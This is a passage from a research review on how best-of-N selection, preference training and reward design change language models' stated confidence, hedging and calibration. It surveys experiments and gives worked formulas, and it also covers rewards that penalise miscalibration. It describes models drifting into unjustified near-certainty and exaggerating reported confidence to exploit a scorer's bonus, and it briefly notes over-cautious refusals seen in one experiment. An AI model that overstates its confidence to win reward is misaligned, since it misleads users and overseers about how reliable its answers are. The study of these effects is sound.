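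The 41.2% doesn't mean that selection made the output worse than the model's. The reported changes imply these Brier scores:

| How the answer was chosen | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 0.55 |
| Best of 32, no bonus | 0.27 |
| Best of 32, largest bonus | 0.39 |
| Best of 32, without seeing which answers are right | 0.60 |

Even with the largest bonus, selected answers had a Brier score well below that of a single answer. The bonus removed about two fifths of the improvement from selection.

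The bottom row comes from a control whose selection rule had no access to the correct answers. The rule replaced the Brier score with $-r(1-r)$, which is highest when the confidence $r$ is close to 0 or 1. The answers it picked had an average confidence of 95.8%, and their Brier score was the only one worse than the unselected model's. A deployed scorer doesn't have the correct answers either, so in that respect this control is closer to ordinary use. But the formula rewards extreme confidence by design, so we can't tell from this result how a real scorer would behave.

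The model was also very poorly calibrated before selection. Putting 50% on every answer would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than any row in the table. The model's accuracy was below 50% on 71 of the 100 tasks, though its token probabilities were often high. In a model that starts out well calibrated, selection might have more room to worsen calibration and less room to improve it.

Lovén and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. All five of their predictions held again, though confidence rose less clearly with the size of the bonus than it had for Qwen. It is not yet known whether much larger models would behave the same way.

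### When selection must widen the gap

The same paper has a proposition about best-of-N that doesn't depend on the experiment. It concerns a question on which the model's true chance of success is below the threshold, and only the answers whose confidence clears that threshold, so all of these answers are overconfident. Among them, best-of-N selection never reduces the average squared difference between confidence and the true chance, and normally increases it.

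The key assumption is that among answers above the threshold, the scorer never gives a more confident answer a lower score than a less confident one. Selecting for high scores therefore tends to favour confident answers, and above the threshold, higher confidence means a bigger gap between confidence and the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 50%, the threshold is 70%, and the model produces answers at 70%, 80% and 90% confidence equally often. The average squared gap is about 0.10. If the scorer always picks the most confident answer from a large sample, the average rises to 0.16.

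If scores rise strictly with confidence across all answers, the gap also keeps growing with N until it equals the gap for the most confident answer the model ever produces. With a noisier scorer, the gap is still at least as large as without selection, but it may not grow steadily.

This is a strong assumption to make about a reward model. The audit by Fein and colleagues found that reward models usually give an answer a lower score when it includes a hedge and is otherwise the same. The proposition also requires more confident answers to score higher when the answers differ in other ways. A reward model breaks the assumption if it scores a thorough answer with mild doubts above a curt and certain one. Lovén and colleagues point out that the gap can then shrink at large N, for instance if the highest-scoring kind of answer is rare and only slightly overconfident.

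Even their own selection rule broke the assumption in 64.4% of the cases where it chose among several answers above the threshold. They reran the Qwen experiment with a rule that obeyed the assumption, and all five predictions passed again. But at the two lower thresholds, the selected answers no longer gathered just above the threshold and moved towards the highest confidence available.

In the proposition, every answer to a question also has the same true chance of being right. This excludes the main benefit of best-of-N, that the scorer may find a right answer among wrong ones. The proposition therefore describes how confidence changes when accuracy does not change.

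### What about a real reward model and hedges in words?

Unlike everyday best-of-N selection, the experiment measured confidence by token probability rather than wording, gave its main selection rule information about which answers were right, and used no trained reward model.

There seems to be no published test without these differences. Such a test would sample several answers to each factual question, use a trained reward model to choose the best, and compare the wording and accuracy of the chosen answers with those of unselected answers.

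In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training, none of which measured the confidence of a model's answers after optimisation. They also retested two published corrections with best-of-N selection on five reward models, tracking answer length, accuracy and win rates but not confidence. They recommend that future work report changes in length, confidence and flattery together.

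Fein and colleagues' audit of five reward models came close to answering this question. They drew 64 candidate answers for each of 512 general prompts and each of a set of maths questions, then used the reward models to select among them. They tested their correction for length this way, but not their similar correction for hedging. They could easily have counted the hedges in the selected answers, though the general prompts have no answer key and maths solutions probably contain few hedges. A set of factual questions would work better.

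Such a test would need only one pool of scored answers to cover every N up to the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues use a formula for the average quality of best-of-N answers, and it works equally well for the share that contain a hedge. Rank all answers to a prompt from the lowest score (0) to the highest (1), and let $h(u)$ be the share of hedged answers at rank $u$. The reader then sees a hedge with probability

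$$\int_0^1 h(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates on the highest scores. At N = 64, nearly half of it falls on the top 1%. The average penalty for hedging, which audits of reward models measure, may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of selection at large N. That effect depends more on whether the highest-scored answers contain hedges.

### Errors among the top-scored answers

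Overconfidence depends on both confidence and accuracy, and researchers have studied the accuracy of the top-ranked answers. If the selected answers become less accurate while their wording stays equally confident, overconfidence grows by as much as accuracy falls, even if no hedges disappear.

Gui and colleagues examined a public collection with 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, scored by 13 reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. For three of those reward models, choosing the best of several programs was worse than taking one at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points when choosing from the largest number of programs.

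Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy fell outside programming when they used a much larger N. They drew up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B and chose among them with a reward model from OpenAssistant. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

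The two results are compatible, since a reward model can rank 32 answers well and still make serious mistakes about the one it scores highest out of 512. For moderate N, selection will usually raise accuracy, so confidence can rise somewhat without becoming overconfidence. At very large N, accuracy may start to fall. If the system also drops hedges, both changes push the output toward overconfidence. Neither paper reports what happened to confidence, so this combined effect is only a prediction.

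### Choosing the answer the model is surest of

A system can also do without a separate scorer and pick the answer in which the model itself was most certain. This selects for confidence openly. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure certainty by how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely:

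$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. The score is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

Kang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer maths problems up to 64 times and kept the answer that scored highest on a measure of certainty. Accuracy with this measure kept improving up to 64 answers, whereas with other measures of certainty it levelled off or fell after 16. But on maths problems with definite answers, choosing the most certain answer was less accurate than a majority vote over the same answers, which Kang and colleagues attribute to some answers having artificially high certainty.

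Their remedy combines certainty with voting. In its simplest form, the most certain of four answers gets four votes, the next gets three, then two, then one, and the votes for matching answers are added together. If the most certain answer is "12" and the next two are both "15", then "15" leads by five votes to four. It wins unless the last answer is also "12", which makes it a tie.

Other results are less favourable to choosing by certainty alone. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested several measures of certainty on programming, competition maths and science questions, and found that picking the most confident answer without a vote was often much worse than picking one at random. *SCATR* (2026) found that selecting by such measures often worked about as well as picking at random, and suggests that models are often too confident in wrong answers and not confident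 enough in right ones.

When this happens, the chosen answers have above-average certainty but average or below-average accuracy, so the output must be more overconfident, as measured by the certainty score, than the model's typical answer. The added overconfidence comes from differences in certainty between answers to the same question that are unrelated to which answer is right.

Even well-calibrated confidence may help little in choosing among answers to the same question, but training can make it more useful. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), choosing by the confidence of a model trained for calibration worked better than a majority vote.

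None of this shows what happens to hedges. Self-certainty is averaged over every token, and a stock phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" is easy to predict after its first word or two, so a hedge might even raise the score. Kang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an older measure, perplexity, on which responses that gave no answer scored as especially confident. These responses often repeated themselves or stopped early. Selecting for token certainty therefore doesn't necessarily select for confident wording.

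### Discarding unfinished answers

Filtering during generation could remove hedges faster than a single round of best-of-N selection at the end, because the same penalty can apply many times. Suppose 80% of answers open with a hedge, and at each cut a hedged answer is 10% less likely to survive than a plain one. If the cuts are independent, 78% of the surviving answers are hedged after one cut, 58% after ten and 33% after twenty.

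A hedge in the opening words can affect every later score, but if it appears only with the final answer, after all the reasoning, the earlier rounds of selection can't have penalised it.

Early filtering may also discard right answers that begin with low confidence. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* compared right and wrong answers to hard problems, which a model solved less than half the time. The right answers began with lower confidence than the wrong ones, and the difference shrank as the answers went on. Keeping only the most confident openings would have favoured wrong answers on these problems, where a warning is most useful.

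Kang and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that confidence can identify correct reasoning from the first few tokens. In their example, a quadratic equation, an early mistake lowered the model's certainty in every later step. Both papers could be right if early confidence is a good sign on easier problems and a bad one on hard problems, but this is a guess, because the papers used different models and measures.

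Some measures give more weight to a single doubtful passage. *SCATR* mentions scores based only on groups of tokens where confidence is low. If a system used such a score to stop answers early, one low-confidence passage could be enough to discard an otherwise good answer. But these scores, too, are based on token probabilities, not wording. To test whether filters remove hedges, a study would have to compare the wording of answers that pass the filter with that of complete answers to the same questions from an unfiltered run.

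## Does training on judged quality make a model more overconfident than its base model?

Training can remove hedges more thoroughly than best-of-N selection, because it changes the model that writes the answers. Lamparth and colleagues write the ideal result of reinforcement learning, which came up earlier, as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ ($\tau$ in the earlier formulas) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

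Suppose a model hedges in 80% of its answers to a question, which is odds of 4 to 1, and raters prefer the plain version of an answer 60:40. A reward model that fits their choices exactly deducts 0.41 points for a hedge, and training multiplies the odds of a hedge by $(2/3)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017:

| β | Odds of a hedge multiplied by | Share of answers with a hedge |
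|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 6% |

If half the answers are right, and readers take a plain answer as 90% confident and a hedged one as 50%, overconfidence grows from 8 to 37 percentage points at $\beta = 0.1$.

In the earlier best-of-N example with Gumbel noise, the hedged share never fell below 73% under the same 60:40 preference. Training can reduce it much further because dividing the score by a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce trained models that hedge by very different amounts.

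The example assumes that hedged and plain answers are equally good in every other way, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops well short of it, so experiments are needed to show whether hedges disappear in practice.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also train on judged quality in rounds, each time sampling answers, keeping those that score well and fine-tuning the model on them. Suppose each round of filtering cuts the odds of a hedge by a third, and the new model's share of hedged answers matches that of its training data. The share then falls from 80% to 73%, 64%, 54%, 44% and, after five rounds, 35%. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.2$ gives the same result, because both methods multiply the odds by $(2/3)^5$.

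The effects of the two methods also add up when a developer uses both, as in *RubricHub*. One round of filtering followed by reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.2$ would leave hedges in 26% of answers.

A filter can reduce hedging without penalizing hedges. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, about 17% of all answers had a hedge, but only 11.1% of the right answers did, so keeping all the right answers and no others would reduce hedging by about a third. Every remaining hedge would be unnecessary, because the answer it qualified would be correct. A model that imitates those answers learns to sound as if it is always right, though it will still make mistakes on new questions.

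The size of this effect depends on the filter and on how closely the new model copies its training data. One could measure it by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the filtered answers and another on a random sample of the same size, then comparing their hedges and errors on new questions.

### Early comparisons

Concern about the effect of post-training on calibration dates from at least 2022. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, and Tian and colleagues cite it as a reason to suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) still cites it as evidence that pretrained models' token probabilities are well calibrated and that post-training makes them significantly less so.

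Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated. They suggest this happens because pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each possible answer occurs, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for putting its probability on the answer people prefer. If the evidence gives one date a 60% chance of being right, a pretrained model does best by assigning that date a probability of about 60%, while a model trained to please a rater does best by giving that date every time.

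Some of this damage may be easy to undo. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF made a model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions look miscalibrated, but that flattening them all by the same rule mostly fixed the problem.

A model's stated confidence can also be better calibrated than its probabilities. Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities of several RLHF-trained models by sampling ten answers to each question, then compared them with the confidence the models stated. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.078 for the sampled probabilities and 0.024 for stated confidence, and ChatGPT's was 0.140 and 0.068. Claude 1's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled probabilities on trivia but worse on science questions (an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216). The comparison shows that damage to a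 model's probabilities needn't carry over to the confidence it states, but it can't show how RLHF affected stated confidence, because all of these models had already been through RLHF.

The main early evidence on verbal confidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who asked models at different stages of training to answer exam questions and express their certainty. The base version of GPT-3 and a version fine-tuned on instructions both used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat models had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

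RLHF produced more strengtheners even though raters slightly preferred plain statements to strengthened ones, possibly because of the prompts. These instructed the models to mark their certainty, which made a plain statement a poor response, and both raters and the reward model rated hedges lower than strengtheners. In ordinary use, the same pressure might lead mostly to plain statements.

This comparison counted phrases without relating the counts to the models' accuracy at each stage. If RLHF also made the models more accurate, some of the added certainty was justified.

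### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of public models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. In each pair, one model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and the other had also been through preference training. When prompted to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the models without preference training gave a range of scores, while the preference-trained ones mostly gave scores near the top.

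They then trained models of their own, and these results are less clear. The table shows the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model that answered six sets of questions without working through them first. The figure in brackets is accuracy plus ECE. This equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average.

| Questions | Fine-tuned only | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with requests for confidence |
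|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 0.09 (97%) | 0.07 (98%) | 0.10 (100%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 (93%) | 0.17 (94%) | 0.22 (100%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 (87%) | 0.43 (89%) | 0.55 (99%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 (91%) | 0.41 (91%) | 0.50 (100%) |
| Object counting | 0.51 (99%) | 0.51 (100%) | 0.50 (100%) |
| Grade-school maths | 0.86 (98%) | 0.88 (99%) | 0.90 (100%) |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but for this model it lowered the ECE on four of the six sets. The model's confidence probably rose a little. On CommonsenseQA, for example, it went from about 93% to 94%, but accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, so the gap between them shrank. For a Mistral model trained the same way, ECE rose on five of the six sets, though by less than 0.02 each time.

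The version in the last column is much more worrying. A quarter of its single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score, and an ordinary reward model judged the answers with the scores attached. After training, the model's confidence scores were near the maximum for every answer and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52).

The two RLHF runs differed mainly in the requests for numerical confidence, so this is fairly good evidence that a reward model's bias toward high confidence affects training when answers state their confidence. Ordinary prompts rarely ask for a number, so this bias has far fewer stated confidence levels to affect.

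### An experiment in which stated confidence didn't rise

Lamparth and colleagues tested this with a newer reward model, the Llama-based Skywork model that had one of the largest penalties for hedging in the audit by Fein and colleagues. They used it to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps on general prompts. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four answers to each prompt and favoured those that scored better than the rest.

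Some runs also had a length penalty, which subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained four models with each penalty and four without one. They asked each model 1,000 trivia questions and had it state a probability with each answer.

| | Before training | No length penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
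| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice exams | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor calibration changed noticeably. If training on judged quality always made models overconfident, training with a reward model that penalized hedging so strongly should have produced some sign of overconfidence.

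With the larger penalty, the model became much more overconfident, but mostly because it made more mistakes. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 43 points, up from 24 in the runs without a penalty. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other 4. The accuracy figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. With the smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to rule out chance.

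Lamparth and colleagues suggest that pressure to be brief removes hedges and pushes the model towards the confident style that reward models score highly. This is plausible, since hedges are easy to cut. But they didn't count hedges. They also didn't check whether the penalised models declined to answer more often, though they consider this unlikely. Declining more often could lower accuracy without adding false statements.

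They also mention an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which a similar length penalty coincided with over-cautious refusals late in training. Miao and colleagues showed this only with examples, but it suggests that a length penalty doesn't always push a model towards confidence.

Any damage from RLHF could have happened before the runs without a penalty began, because the starting model had already been through its developer's post-training and had an ECE of 0.26. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, and they describe 600 steps as short.

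The experiment also measured confidence stated as numbers, not hedges in ordinary answers, where the reward model could have penalised them. Nobody knows how much training reduced those hedges. The reduction could have been large, because the KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.02$). At that setting, by the formula, a 60:40 preference for unhedged answers would cut the hedged share from 80% to about six answers in a billion.

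### Rewards for right answers

Many developers now also train models with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No human or model judges the tone, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Kalai and colleagues find this flaw in benchmarks too.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what this does to a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, in which a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs that it needed, so that many answers would be uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

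| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |

After training, the model looked better calibrated on HotpotQA, the task it had practised, but worse on the other tasks. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, suggests that its confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, more than confidence did. On the other tasks accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the extra confidence was unjustified.

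A developer who checked calibration only on the trained task would have concluded that training helped. Damani and colleagues found the same improvement when they trained a model on maths and tested it on maths. Its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.39 to 0.26.

This result also limits what one can conclude from Leng and colleagues' experiment. Here the model ended up almost completely certain even though the reward never scored a stated confidence, which the researchers asked for only in testing. This may have happened because there was no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, or because practice at committing to a single answer made it act sure everywhere, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

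Calibration can get worse on familiar material too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but a measure of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Two other studies from 2026 found little or no harm. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed the model's confidence, but the model already gave most of its answers a confidence close to 1 before this training, so it had little room to become more confident.

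*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three kinds of training on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034. Reinforcement learning lowered it slightly, to 0.135, because accuracy rose, but the model became hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.809). Direct preference optimisation had a similar effect.

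So supervised fine-tuning did well in both studies. But it trained the models on known right answers to the kinds of questions in the tests, which is very different from training them to imitate answers that a scorer rated highly.

### Following one model through its training

The most direct way to answer the question is to test the same model after each stage of training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Alignment Paradox* with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published each intermediate version. Tülu 3 starts from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then training with right-or-wrong rewards.

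Each version answered 22,267 factual questions. The researchers called an answer near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, using the geometric mean. The third column below follows from their counts:

| After this stage | Near-certain answers | Share of these that were right | Near-certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7% | 96% | 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 92% | 258 |
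| Preference training | 24% | 88% | 621 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 28% | 87% | 852 |

The base model's near-certain answers were right 96% of the time, about what its probabilities implied. By the end of training, 87% were right, so the model had become overconfident in these answers. The number of near-certain errors grew more than thirteenfold, but this overstates the loss of calibration because the model also gave about four times as many near-certain answers.

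Only part of this increase comes from training on judged quality. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples and gets no scores, quadrupled the near-certain errors. Preference training then multiplied them by 2.4, and the last stage by 1.4. The developers had carefully selected the fine-tuning examples, which may have contributed, but there was no version trained on unselected examples for comparison.

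Token probabilities can also misrepresent a model's confidence. Huang and colleagues followed a second model, Zephyr, from its base through the same first two stages. Its near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after preference training. They fell after fine-tuning because the model answered in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability. When the researchers lowered the confidence threshold from 95% to 80%, the fine-tuned model made slightly more errors above it than the base model did.

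The format of the prompt matters even more. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, while base models receive plain text to complete. Huang and colleagues tried both on three post-trained models and counted near-certain errors:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
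| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights explain most of the increase. This seems wrong, because switching to the plain format removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The post-trained models still made at least four times as many near-certain errors as their base models when the format was the same.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes 38, 23 or 63 near-certain errors, depending on the table. The post-trained version is less accurate than the base model in one table and more accurate in another. The increase in near-certain errors appears in all of these tables.

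Even a correct overall figure can hide changes within an answer, so how good a training method looks can depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured models' confidence before, during and after their reasoning on maths problems. Reinforcement learning gave the most useful confidence signal for combining finished answers, and supervised fine-tuning gave the best one for deciding when to stop early. On-policy distillation gave the most useful signal before reasoning began, but later in the answer higher confidence could go with more errors.

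### Why the results disagree

Here are the main before-and-after results side by side:

| Comparison | Starting model | What was measured | Change in confidence | Change in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues, Llama, ordinary RLHF | Fine-tuned | Stated number | Slightly up | Better on four of six sets |
| Leng and colleagues, Llama, with requests for confidence | Fine-tuned | Stated number | Up to nearly 100% | Worse on five of six sets |
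| Lamparth and colleagues, no length penalty | Already post-trained | Stated number | None | None |
| Damani and colleagues, trained task | Pretrained | Stated number | Up to nearly 100% | Better |
| Damani and colleagues, other tasks | Pretrained | Stated number | Up to nearly 100% | Worse |
| Huang and colleagues, Tülu 3 | Pretrained | Token probability | Four times as many near-certain answers | Worse among those answers |

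Much of the disagreement is about calibration, not confidence. Confidence rose or stayed level in every row, and calibration improved only where accuracy rose faster than confidence. The choice of test questions therefore matters, because training on judged quality or on right answers can raise accuracy on similar questions but may also make the model more confident on questions where it has learned nothing.

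The starting model matters too. The two experiments that began with a pretrained model found large increases in confidence, while those that began with a model already trained with reinforcement learning mostly found small increases or none. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* is an exception, since Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained and still became more confident. A null result from an already post-trained model shows only that one more round of training did not raise confidence, not that post-training as a whole has no effect on it.

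Training length and the strength of the KL penalty also differed between studies, which makes their results harder to compare. Model size seems to matter less. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found no consistent trend in calibration across sizes, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, errors made with near-certainty multiplied after post-training in both the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. The clearest controlled comparison is between Leng and colleagues' two RLHF runs, where adding requests for a confidence score led to near-total certainty instead of a small change.

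The evidence is much thinner for hedges in words. Zhou and colleagues' models date from 2023 or earlier, and the newer experiments measured numbers or probabilities. A stronger test would train two copies of one fine-tuned model that hasn't been through RLHF, the first with an ordinary reward model and the second with a reward model corrected so that hedges don't affect its scores. Both copies would then answer the same factual questions without being asked how certain they were. If the first copy hedged less and was no more accurate, the ordinary reward model's bias against hedging would be the likely cause.

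## How can training reward calibrated uncertainty?

Instead of only removing a reward model's dislike of hedges, a developer can have the model state its confidence and reward it for getting that confidence right. One simple reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

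$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is a penalty that is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 points on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.20. Better answers also earn more, so a model that states 80% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.64.

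This reward requires more than honesty in the earlier sense, which meant only that a model reports its own probability. A model loses points each time it confidently repeats a mistake, which encourages it to learn which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

### What a bonus for confidence does

Now suppose a scorer that likes assurance adds 0.2 times the stated confidence. The average reward becomes $p^2 - (q-p)^2 + 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = p + 0.1$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

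| Stated confidence | Average reward | Average reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best report is now 70%. Every other report also rises by ten points, up to a maximum of 100%, so the model would report 100% confidence in an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct.

Lovén and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the Brier score has weight $w_C$ and a straight-line bonus has weight $w_A$, the best report rises by $w_A/(2w_C)$. (Their abstract mentions only bonuses that don't follow a straight line, but a proposition in the paper covers any bonus that varies with stated confidence.)

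A bonus for reaching a threshold, like the one in the best-of-N experiment, can distort reported confidence more. Suppose any report of 90% or higher gets an extra 0.2 points. Exaggerating then raises the expected score whenever $(0.9-p)^2 < 0.2$, which includes any chance $p$ of being correct from about 45% up to 90%. The model would report 90% for an answer with a 50% chance and for one with an 85% chance, so a reader couldn't tell them apart.

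Suppose a developer adds the Brier term to a reward model's score, and the reward model gives an answer 0.41 more points at 90% confidence than at 50%, which matches the 60:40 preference in the earlier examples. If this bonus rises linearly with stated confidence, it equals about 1 point times that confidence. By the same arithmetic, the confidence with the highest expected score would then rise by about 50 percentage points. Giving the Brier term ten times the weight would reduce that increase to about 5 percentage points.

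Lovén and colleagues prove, under some conditions on how the model's reports vary, that gradient-based training moves away from calibrated reports whenever such a bonus exists. The model doesn't have to work out the incentive for this to happen. Detecting the exaggeration also takes a lot of data. By their formula, detecting a ten-point exaggeration with error rates of 5% takes about 600 answers at one confidence level, and detecting a five-point exaggeration takes about 2,400.

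### Scoring confidence against known answers

Damani and colleagues trained a model with the reward described above, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model first reasons about the question and gives an answer. It then writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and states its confidence in the answer. The reward depends on the answer and the confidence but not on the analysis.

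They used the same pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and the same HotpotQA questions as in their experiment with right-or-wrong rewards. They also tried switching the written analysis on and off, and adding a separate classifier to predict whether an answer was right:

| Training and testing | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
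| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to reflect on its uncertainty helped only a little, and the RLCR model kept most of its calibration when it skipped the uncertainty analysis. Skipping it also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

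MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the result on HotpotQA, the task used in training. On the other question sets, the error fell by a little more than half, to 0.21, which is still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model could also state high confidence in several contradictory answers, with the total exceeding 100%.

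*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score instead. At confidence $q$, a right answer scores $\log q$ and a wrong one scores $\log(1-q)$. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer loses 2.3 points at 90% confidence and 4.6 points at 99%. At 100% the penalty would be infinite, so the paper caps it.

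Their model writes its answer first, and training then treats that answer as fixed. The reward affects only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, so the model can't improve its score by changing the answer.

On TriviaQA, this training reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.35 to 0.02 and left accuracy at 63%. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.86. Calibration improved unevenly on questions outside the training set. ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, although AUROC improved there too.

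### Averaging over error penalties

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer so that it can decide whether to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* first tried this directly. Each training question included a random confidence threshold $t$, and the model lost $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.

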